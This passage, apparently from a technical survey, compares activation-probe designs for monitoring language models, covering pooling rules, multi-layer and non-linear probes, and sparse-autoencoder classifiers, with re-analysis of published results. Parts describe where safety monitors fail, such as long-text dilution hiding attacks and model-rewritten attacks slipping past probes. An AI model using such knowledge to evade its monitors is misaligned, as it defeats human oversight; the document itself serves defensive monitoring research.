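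Kramár and colleagues add a step before the heads. A small neural network with two layers of 100 units turns each activation $x_t$ into a vector $y_t$, from which the heads compute their scores. They then propose two ways to stop long texts from diluting the evidence. MultiMax, the simpler of the two, discards the attention weights and lets each of $H$ heads report its highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t\; v_h \cdot y_t,$$

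where $v_h$ is the scoring vector of head $h$. With one head this is ordinary max pooling of the scores. Each further head can pick a different token, which may add evidence but also creates another opportunity for a stray high score.

Rolling-window attention computes the attention-weighted average separately within each short window, then takes the maximum:

$$f_{\text{roll-attn}} = \max_{t \geq m}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{a_j}\, s_j}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{a_j}}.$$

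The default is a ten-token window and ten heads; the formula shows one head. A harmful token therefore shares attention weight with only nine others, however long the text is. The learned weights also help when the evidence is scattered. If the harmful tokens were a hundred tokens apart, each would get most of the weight in its own window and the text would score +5.0, where plain rolling means gave −0.3. But a stray benign token would also score +5.0 if the query gave it the same attention score as a harmful one. The table assumes the stray token's attention score is 0.

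| Pooling rule | Passage in 1,000 tokens | Same passage in 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token (benign) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean | −0.93 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Max, or MultiMax with one head | +6.00 | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | +5.42 | −0.31 | +2.66 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | −0.72 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +5.99 | +5.99 | +2.50 |
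| Rolling mean, window of 10 | +6.00 | +6.00 | −0.30 |
| Attention, one head | +1.49 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Rolling-window attention, window of 10 | +6.00 | +6.00 | −0.30 |

Only the two window rules get all three texts right, but the example favours them, because the harmful passage exactly fills a window.

### Conversations of ordinary length

Simple averages do well on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining linear token scores to detect high-stakes conversations: last token, mean, max, rolling mean, softmax and one-head attention. They tested all six on external datasets that included medical notes, requests involving tools and conversations about mental health.

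Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with only small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUC on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Using only the last token consistently gave poor results. Max pooling and rolling means did worse than the top three on most datasets but nearly matched them on one set of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in those conversations depend on specific words, while in most others they depend on the whole context. With little training data, mean pooling did best of the rules they compared, which makes sense because it requires learning only one vector.

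Even with learned weights, a stray word could change the attention probe's rating. In one of about 100 hand-written test cases, the probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes. Without the word "emergency", it rated the message as low-stakes.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar ranking when they tested their designs on a range of classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, including news topics, ethical judgements and truthfulness. Here the training and test texts came from the same distribution. The median AUC was about 0.98 for ten-head attention and about 0.95 for logistic regression from earlier work. Designs based on a maximum or on rolling windows did slightly worse than plain attention. We can't credit the gain over logistic regression to pooling alone, because these attention probes also contain the small neural network.

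A probe can rank answers well and still give unrealistic probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would turn out correct. Attention probes ranked the answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance pooling, a non-linear alternative, ranked them about as well and gave more realistic probabilities. Overconfidence matters if an operator reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance, but less so if the operator only compares scores with a threshold.

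### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested cyberattack probes on texts far longer than those in training. The probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training examples were 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens each.

The test included ordinary coding requests combined with whole code repositories, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and long attack prompts built in a similar way. The team excluded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attack prompts because the underlying requests matched ones in the training data. It trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on the validation texts. As before, the weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.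 The team also used the validation texts, which were all short, to set the threshold.

The table gives the main results, with three prompted language models for comparison. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that another model rephrased to get past a monitor.

| Detector | Long benign flagged | Long attacks missed | Short benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
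|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
| Design from automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
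| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 15.3% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 11.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
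| Attention in training, scored with MultiMax | 44.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 38.5% | 38.14% |

The dilution in the toy example also appears in these results. The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.1% of the long attacks. The attention probe missed 87.9%, although it did nearly as well as rolling attention on short attacks. Rolling attention missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, but it flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts. Both attention designs use the same kind of per-token network and learned weights, so this comparison is good evidence that the pooling rule caused the attention probe's failure. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax partly to stop attention probes from flagging too many long texts, but in their table the attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed most of the long attacks.

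The designs that rely on a bare maximum instead raised too many false alarms. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of the long benign prompts. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 13.6% of those prompts and 75.4% of innocent multi-turn conversations about security. This is partly because a maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, so a threshold that suits short texts is too low for long ones. The table gives each design's errors at a single threshold, so it doesn't show how many of these false alarms a higher threshold would remove while still catching the attacks.

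The table may also understate how well linear probes can perform. In the tests on Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with their own set-up had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute this to training settings tuned for probes with at least ten to a hundred times as many parameters. If the same problem affected the Gemini experiments, a well-fitted linear probe would do better than the table suggests. It would still average over all tokens, however, so a few harmful tokens among 900,000 would have almost no weight.

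Even the good pooling rules can miss many attacks, and no design was best on every kind of text. Rolling attention missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a collection of known jailbreaks, however, it missed 2.4%, compared with 8.7% for Flash and 70.5% for the linear mean.

### Long training texts or a better rule

An attention probe can learn to handle long texts if it trains on them. With long prompts in the training data, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, and its weighted error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe in the table. The plain attention rule is therefore expressive enough for the task. Training on short texts did not require the probe to give harmful tokens attention scores large enough for long texts.

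Training on long texts took 22 times the computing resources. If each token's activation has 5,000 two-byte numbers, a million-token prompt takes up 10 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all the activations from long texts into their accelerator chips' memory, so they had to move data in and out during training. Rolling attention achieved a similar weighted error without any long training texts, which is a strong reason to use it if a developer expects to retrain probes often or compare many designs.

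The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic test selects the versions to build on. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Early in the run it arrived at MultiMax, with one addition: learned weights for combining the heads, in place of a plain sum. The final design is more complicated. It multiplies each token's scores by learned positive gates, then keeps both the highest and the lowest gated score from each head:

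$$g_t = (W_{\text{proj}}\, y_t) \odot \mathrm{softplus}(W_{\text{gate}}\, y_t), \qquad f = W_{\text{out}} \cdot \big[\max_t g_t,\; -\min_t g_t\big].$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Softplus is a smooth function whose output is always positive, so a gate can strengthen or weaken a score but not reverse its sign. Keeping the minimum as well lets strong evidence that a text is innocent affect the result. Two training penalties keep the weights small and push the heads towards different directions.

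This process closed about half of the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one, by the search's own measure. The gain in the main table is smaller, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues believe that some of the apparent early progress came from lucky seeds. The comparison with long-text training is also imperfect, because the probe's weights came only from short texts but the search used errors on long texts to decide which designs to keep. In the design's favour, it did about as well as plain attention on Gemma-2-9B with different data.

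### How firm is the ranking?

In the main table of Kramár and colleagues, rolling attention scored with MultiMax has a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts their statement that the probe outperforms all the prompted language models. The best probe whose training included long texts has an error of 2.38%, which is also higher than both. Of the three language models, only Flash Lite does worse than these probes. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run, so they can still be useful, especially as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a language model.

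The paper gives each missed-attack rate a weight of 5 in the weighted error, but the published errors match the rates in the table only with a weight of 2. Recalculating with a weight of 5 gives about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for rolling attention scored with MultiMax, 4.1% for Pro and 4.2% for ordinary rolling attention. Flash still has the lowest error, but the linear mean rises to 12.3% and falls behind the moving average, at 8.5%, because missed attacks now count for more.

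Rolling attention did beat both language models under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks one fifth as much. Its versions with 10 and 20 heads had errors of 0.88% and 0.87%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. So whether a probe beats a language model here depends partly on how much weight a developer gives to missed attacks relative to false alarms.

Random variation between seeds also limits the comparison. To estimate it, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the results of their 100 seeds and selected the best seed each time. Rolling attention had a lower test error than the linear probes in every draw, than plain attention in more than 99.6% of draws, and than the design from the automated search in only 51%. Rolling attention is therefore reliably better than the older rules on these test sets, but the order among the best new designs is close to chance.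 The error bars for the probes cover only the choice of seed, not the limited number of test prompts. For instance, there appear to be only 61 innocent multi-turn conversations, since every published rate for them is a multiple of 1/61.

For a typical seed, probe design mattered much more than seed selection. The median seed had a test error of 6.4% for the linear mean and 2.7% for rolling attention, while choosing the seed with the lowest validation error usually reduced the error by about 0.3 percentage points. But validation error may have been a poor guide to the best seed. The best attention seed on the test data had an error of 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for the seed chosen by validation error. It would be very hard to reach 1.8% while missing most of the long attacks, so at least one attention probe probably learned to handle long texts from short ones alone. A modest number of long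 validation texts might have identified it, using far fewer resources than training on long texts.

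## Do several layers or a non-linear probe do better?

Even with a better pooling rule, the simplest probe reads only one layer and scores each token with a weighted sum. A developer can have the probe read more layers or combine features non-linearly, for example by multiplying them. Either change usually helps a little on data like the training data. In three studies from 2026, the average gains over the nearest linear baseline range from about one to six percentage points. These gains are much less certain on data unlike the training data.

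### Reading more than one layer

The most direct method is concatenation, which joins the activations from several layers end to end. If $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, a linear probe on the joined vector computes

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot x_\ell + b,$$

with separate weights for each layer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes a linear probe that reads all layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum, $x_{20} - x_{10}$ is exactly what layers 11 to 20 have added. A concatenated probe can isolate that contribution by giving the two layers opposite weights, which a linear probe on one layer can't do. In return it has far more to learn: 30 layers of 5,000 numbers require 150,001 parameters instead of 5,001.

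Averaging the activations over layers keeps the probe small, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. That assumption fails for the negated statements that Marks and Tegmark studied. The axis for these statements reversed between early and late layers, so averaging over those layers would partly cancel the signal.

An ensemble instead trains one probe per layer and combines their outputs. The developer can average the scores, take a vote, or learn a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer's score $s_\ell$ and compute $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell + c$. If the probes are linear, an average or weighted sum of their scores is still a linear function of the concatenated activations, so a single linear probe on those activations could express it too. A vote is non-linear because it applies a threshold to each score first.

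Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. Three probes that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, give a majority vote that is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always fail on the same texts, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. For averaged scores, suppose each of $K$ probes has noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is

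$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Averaging over 12 layers leaves 8% of the original variance if the layers are uncorrelated, but 91% if their correlation is 0.9. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so we should expect high correlations and small gains.

Convenience may be the better reason to read several layers. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) use learned layer weights to avoid searching for the best layer for each new task. Their single-layer results suggest that the choice of layer mattered little for harmful responses. In a 32-layer model, the best AUC at each layer from 8 to 24 was between 0.935 and 0.952. They state that the multi-layer probe matches or slightly beats single-layer ones, but the table they cite contains only single-layer results.

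### A pattern that no linear probe can read

Suppose the target model has answered a yes-or-no question, and its activation contains two features. Feature $a$ is +1 if the model answered yes and −1 if it answered no. Feature $b$ is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The answer is correct when $a$ and $b$ match, so the label is the sign of $ab$. The mismatch case is called "exclusive or".

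| Model's answer | Correct answer | $a$ | $b$ | Label, $ab$ | Linear, $a+b-1$ | Small MLP, $\lvert a+b\rvert-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Yes | No | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| No | Yes | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| No | No | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |

The linear probe in the table gets three cases right, and no linear probe can do better. For any weights, the features cancel, so the scores of the two true answers add up to $2b_0$, where $b_0$ is the probe's constant, and so do the scores of the two false answers. To get all four right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative. Every linear probe also has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because both classes lie symmetrically around zero.

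One product term, $ab$, gets all four cases right. An MLP with two hidden units does too, because it can compute $|a+b|$ as $\max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b)$.

Reading more layers solves the problem only if the target model itself multiplies $a$ and $b$. If a later layer writes $ab$ into the residual stream as a third feature, a linear probe on that layer succeeds. If every layer contains only $a$ and $b$, a linear probe fails even on all the layers concatenated. A non-linear probe would still succeed, but by computing the match itself.

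### Adding products by degree

A polynomial probe adds products of the activation's numbers to the weighted sum. Writing out every product is expensive: an activation of 5,000 numbers has about 12.5 million products of two and 21 billion products of three. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by using powers of a limited number of learned projections:

$$f_N(x) = b + w \cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{N} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot x)^k.$$

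Each direction $u_{k,r}$ gives one number, which the probe raises to the power $k$ and multiplies by a learned weight $\lambda_{k,r}$. With 64 directions per degree, each extra degree adds about 320,000 parameters. The exclusive-or example needs only one direction, because $(a+b)^2 - 2 = 2ab$ when both features are ±1.

The developer trains the probe one degree at a time, fitting the linear part, freezing it, then fitting the squared terms, freezing those, and so on. The sum therefore works as a probe when cut off at any degree, and with only the linear part it is an ordinary linear probe. An operator can choose one degree for all traffic or let the probe stop early. For example, it might stop after the linear part if the probability is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and otherwise add the squared terms and check again. Easy texts then take no more compute than they would with a linear probe.

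With early stopping, however, the higher terms can't correct a confident mistake by the lower ones. If the linear part were the one in the table, the true "no" would get a score of −3, or a probability of 0.047, and evaluation would stop there with the wrong verdict.

These truncated polynomials matched or beat MLP probes of the same size on two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, across four models with up to 30 billion parameters. Because the probes were the same size, any advantage is less likely to come from having more parameters.

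### Products within each token

A bilinear probe multiplies two different projections, $(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. Covariance pooling, which Sarfati and colleagues used in their forecasting study, computes many such products at each token and averages them over the text:

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (L^\top x_t)(R^\top x_t)^\top.$$

The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ each reduce an activation to 64 numbers, so $\phi$ is a 64 × 64 table of averaged products. A final layer of weights $W$ turns the table into a score. Multiplying this out gives

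$$f(X) = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top M x_t, \qquad M = L W R^\top,$$

so a covariance probe is a second-degree polynomial at each token, followed by mean pooling.

Multiplying features before averaging over tokens can preserve information that averaging first loses. Suppose one text has two tokens with features $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and another has $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,+1)$. The average activation is $(0,0)$ in both, so a probe that averages first gives both texts the same score, even if it then applies a large neural network. The average product of the two features is +1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

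On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe did slightly better than a mean-pooled linear probe, with an AUC of 0.790 compared with 0.768. The two probes read different layers, 26 and 28, and had different training schedules, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

Sarfati and colleagues measured the probes' calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share that turned out correct. The covariance probe on their main forecasting model had an error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words, although the two ranked forecasts about equally well (0.756 and 0.758). But a linear probe can be well calibrated too. The mean-pooled linear probe on GLM-4.7-Flash had an error of 0.054, and on GLM-4.5-Air a linear probe had the lowest error of any probe, 0.097.

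### Separating the effect of layers from the effect of non-linearity

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested whether reading several layers or making the probe non-linear improves how well it identifies the steps a model needs in its written solution to a maths problem.

To label the steps, they used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, and marked those with too little influence on the answer as removable. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened solution remained plausible to the model. They labelled the steps that were left as important. They excluded the steps deleted in this second stage, so the dataset contained only the clearest cases, and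 balanced the two classes so that guessing would score 50%.

Every probe read activations averaged over the tokens of one step. Some probes also averaged over layers, while "layerwise" probes received all layers concatenated. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five target models, calculated from the published results. The MLPs have 128 hidden units.

| Probe | Layers | HARP problems | MATH-500 problems |
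|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | averaged | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Linear | concatenated | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| MLP | averaged | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| MLP | concatenated | 81.4% | 82.2% |

On HARP, concatenating the layers adds 2.6 points to the linear probe, replacing the probe with an MLP adds 4.2, and doing both adds 5.6. On MATH-500 the gains are 3.6, 3.9 and 4.4. The gains from the two changes therefore overlap, especially on MATH-500. One explanation is that some layers already contain combinations of features that an MLP would otherwise have to compute.

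Layerwise MLPs were best or tied for best on nine of the ten model-dataset pairs, counting every width the team tried. With 128 units, they beat a layerwise linear probe by 2.1 to 5.0 points on HARP. On MATH-500, they ranged from 2.1 points worse to 2.9 points better. MATH-500 has 500 problems and HARP has 4,780, so the probes had much less training data on MATH-500 and the results are noisier. The margin of error on one layerwise linear probe there is 3.7 points.

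Still larger probes helped little or not at all. Widening the layerwise MLP from 16 to 4,096 units raised its average on HARP from 80.6% to 81.3%, slightly below the result with 128 units. Some deeper MLPs did worse. On MATH-500, a five-layer MLP with 128 units, applied to the average of the layers, scored below the linear probe for two of the five models. Nikankin and colleagues also tried small one- and two-layer transformers that received the activations of every token and layer. They report that these did worse than the simpler probes and took substantially more compute to train, but give no accuracies for them.

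The more powerful probe also couldn't make up for missing information. When the target model processed each step alone, without the problem or the earlier steps, the linear probe averaged 64.5% on HARP and the layerwise MLP 65.2%, so the MLP's advantage fell from 5.6 points to 0.7.

All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The team reported each probe's best evaluation result over 30 rounds of training, which favours probes whose results fluctuate. It also appears to have split the data by step instead of by problem, so steps from one solution could occur in both the training and evaluation data. A flexible probe is better able to exploit the similarities between those steps.

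### Tens of millions of parameters for about one point

Chrabąszcz and colleagues use far larger probes, with 46 to 86 million parameters. These probes use a reasoning model's activations during the prompt and the chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to predict whether its final response will be harmful.

At each of 12 to 14 layers, an MLP $\phi_\ell$ turns every activation into 256 numbers. The probe takes the maximum of each number over all tokens and scores the result with a weight vector. A learned sum then combines the layers:

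$$s_\ell = w_\ell \cdot \max_t \phi_\ell(x_{\ell,t}) + b_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell + c\Big).$$

This rule takes the maximum of each number separately before scoring, unlike ordinary max pooling. Some weights in $w_\ell$ are negative, so an extra token can lower the score as well as raise it.

The study has no plain linear baseline. The closest baseline averages the activations over tokens at each layer, fits a Gaussian to each class, and combines the layers with logistic regression. The Gaussian classifier is linear if both classes share a covariance matrix, as in LDA. The baseline also uses a different pooling rule, so the comparison changes two things at once. The AUCs below are averages over seven target models on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

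| Training data | Gaussian baseline | Large probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target model's own reasoning and responses | 0.954 | 0.960 | +0.007 |
| Existing conversations, in chat format | 0.924 | 0.940 | +0.016 |
| Existing conversations, inside a fixed template | 0.931 | 0.921 | −0.010 |
| Existing responses alone, inside a template | 0.844 | 0.878 | +0.034 |

Over all four kinds of training data, the large probe scored higher, at 0.925 against 0.913. It did worse on templated conversations entirely because of two Gemma 4 models, scoring 0.862 against 0.953 on one and 0.817 against 0.903 on the other. On the other five models it was ahead by 0.013 to 0.025.

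In the version first submitted for review, the Gaussian baseline scored near chance because its scores were computed in a 16-bit number format. This would have made the large probe look indispensable. The two class scores were in the thousands and differed by about 1, but at that size the format can only represent numbers 8 to 16 apart, so rounding erased the difference. With 32-bit numbers, the baseline did almost as well as the large probe.

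### When the gain survives a change of data

A non-linear probe can be expected to keep its advantage on new data only if the training data include the cases that distinguish the real pattern from simpler ones. In the exclusive-or example, suppose the training data contain no case in which the model truthfully answers no. The linear probe $a+b-1$ then fits all three remaining cases, and so do the product $ab$ and many different MLPs. One of these MLPs, $\max(0, a+b) - 1$, would classify the missing case as a lie, while the one in the table would classify it as true. Both fit the training data equally well.

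High powers also make a probe more sensitive to the size of the activations. If activation vectors are 20% longer on a new kind of text, a linear term grows by 20%, a squared term by 44% and a fifth-degree term by 149%. A threshold that worked on the old texts may then be badly wrong on the new ones.

The training data are often a bigger problem than the probe's linearity. Natarajan and colleagues' general-purpose deception probe failed on several datasets where a linear probe trained on data like that in the dataset was almost perfect. The general-purpose probe therefore needed different training examples more than it needed a non-linear readout.

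Chrabąszcz and colleagues' large probes also did worse on a new kind of data. Trained on templated conversations from WildGuardMix, they averaged an AUC of 0.918 on its test set but 0.659 on Aegis, another safety dataset. On one Gemma model the AUC was 0.307, worse than guessing. The study doesn't report how the Gaussian baseline did on Aegis, so we can't tell whether a simpler probe would have lost less. Neither of the other two 2026 studies reports a comparison between a non-linear probe and a linear one on a new kind of data.

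A second classifier recovered much of the loss. Chrabąszcz and colleagues recorded the probe's output after every token and summarised this trajectory with features such as its slope, variance and final value. They then trained a random forest, a non-linear classifier made of many decision trees, on these features. The random forest raised the average AUC on Aegis to 0.816 without any Aegis training data, and to 0.897 with it. Better labels may explain part of the improvement, because the probe was trained on the datasets' existing labels, while the random forest was trained on what the target model actually did.

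On maths problems, the gain from trajectories depended much more on the source of the training data. The random forest beat the probe by 20 points of AUC at predicting wrong answers to the school-level problems in GSM8K when it trained on other GSM8K problems. When it trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, it did substantially worse than the probe on GSM8K for the five Qwen and Llama models. It still beat the probe only for the two Gemma models, by 24 and 57 points, and their original probes were the weakest on GSM8K.

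## Do sparse autoencoder features make better classifiers?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from unlabelled text, before anyone has decided what to classify, whereas an MLP probe learns its non-linear terms from labelled examples. The SAE represents each activation as a short list of active features, many of which people can describe in words, and a developer then fits a simple classifier to those features. In most careful comparisons, this classifier is no better than a good probe on the raw activations, and often slightly worse. Exceptions include one reported commercial use, and readable features can also help developers find mistakes in their training data.

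### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE is a small neural network that takes an activation $x$ apart and rebuilds it:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsify}(W x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W$ has one row per feature. The sparsifying step sets most of the resulting numbers to zero, so $z$ has many entries but few active ones. The decoder then adds up the columns of $D$, one direction per feature, in the amounts given by $z$. Training on activations from ordinary text minimises

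$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that this penalty also shrinks the values of the features that remain active. Newer designs avoid the shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

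These networks can be very large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For a GPT-4o model, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an SAE with 512,000 features, 64 of them active per token, on more than 140 billion tokens. Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate the feature most and asking for a description.

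### Building the classifier

The developer first pools each feature over the tokens of a text, often by taking its maximum, $u_i = \max_t z_{t,i}$. The next step is to compare the average of $u_i$ on positive and negative training texts,

$$\Delta_i = \big|\bar{u}_i^{+} - \bar{u}_i^{-}\big|,$$

and keep the $k$ features with the largest differences. Logistic regression then fits one weight $v_i$ per selected feature, as in an ordinary linear probe. A penalty on $\sum_i |v_i|$ pushes some of these weights to exactly zero. Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 features worked best, but with all their training data, ten were enough for competitive results on harassment. Maximum pooling isn't always the right choice. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports slightly better results with the mean on 35 tasks such as identifying a text's topic or language.

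### What sparsity might add, and what it loses

A classifier with 16 inputs has far fewer weights to fit than an ordinary linear probe. The SAE has already learned its directions from unlabelled text, so the labelled examples are needed only to select and weight them. If the features match real concepts, a sparse classifier might also ignore minor spurious cues, and a developer could read the names of its inputs and delete the irrelevant ones.

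The main drawback is that the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeps only the largest.

| Label | Activation | Dot products | Features kept | Reconstruction | Raw score along $(0.8,-0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
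| Positive | (3.4, 3.7) | 3.4, 3.7, 5.0 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | +0.5 |
| Negative | (2.6, 4.3) | 2.6, 4.3, 5.0 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | −0.5 |

If two activations have the same SAE features, no classifier on those features can tell them apart. A linear probe on the raw activations may still separate them because it can use any direction, including those the SAE treats as error. Selecting only $k$ features discards even more information.

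The SAE classifier has one theoretical advantage over a linear probe. Its features switch on above a threshold, which makes it a neural network with a frozen hidden layer. In the earlier exclusive-or example, one feature for "answered yes, and yes is correct" and another for "answered no, and no is correct" would solve the problem. But the SAE would have to learn those two features without labels.

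### A test on 113 datasets

The most thorough comparison is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one statement implies another. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs that Google had released. The team repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

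The five baselines on the raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of baseline methods improves classification. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Selecting on validation data avoids choosing an SAE probe because of a lucky test result. This requires validation data that resemble the test data, so for noisy labels and distribution shift they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

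| Condition | What varied | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Selected on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
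| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with changed language, names or difficulty | Often worse than logistic regression |

The procedure selected SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in the scarce and imbalanced conditions, so they had many chances to improve the results. Adding several SAE probes at once makes the procedure more likely to select a bad one because of validation noise. But SAE probes also had a lower average AUC than logistic regression in direct comparisons, so the selection procedure can't explain the whole result.

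The scarce-data result is the strongest evidence against SAEs, because good ready-made features should help most when labels are few. SAE probes may still do well in particular cases, such as the large sets of generated positives that Tyagi and Heimersheim tried.

### Much of the disagreement comes from pooling

Earlier work was more favourable to SAE features. In an informal Anthropic report, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. With maximum pooling, SAE features matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic test sets, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

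In that comparison, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, the raw baseline took the maximum of each activation dimension separately across tokens. This is a poor way to pool raw activations because a concept's direction usually spreads over many dimensions, and their maxima may come from different tokens. The pooled vector can therefore point in a direction that no token's activation had. An SAE feature already corresponds to one direction, so its maximum shows how strongly that direction occurred anywhere in the text.

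Kantamneni and colleagues then gave both sides better pooling on a random subset of their tasks. The baselines gained an attention probe.

| SAE probe | Raw-activation baseline | Share of tasks the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46, although the paper gives the size of the subset as 60. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is only about five tasks, but it still shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

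Tillman and Mossing's positive result also lacks a comparison with an attention probe. They tested detection of harassment, violence, wrong factual answers and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE features beat a probe on the last token's raw activations for most of these tasks. On film reviews, max pooling did worse with little training data, probably because the last token already summed up the sentiment and other tokens added noise.

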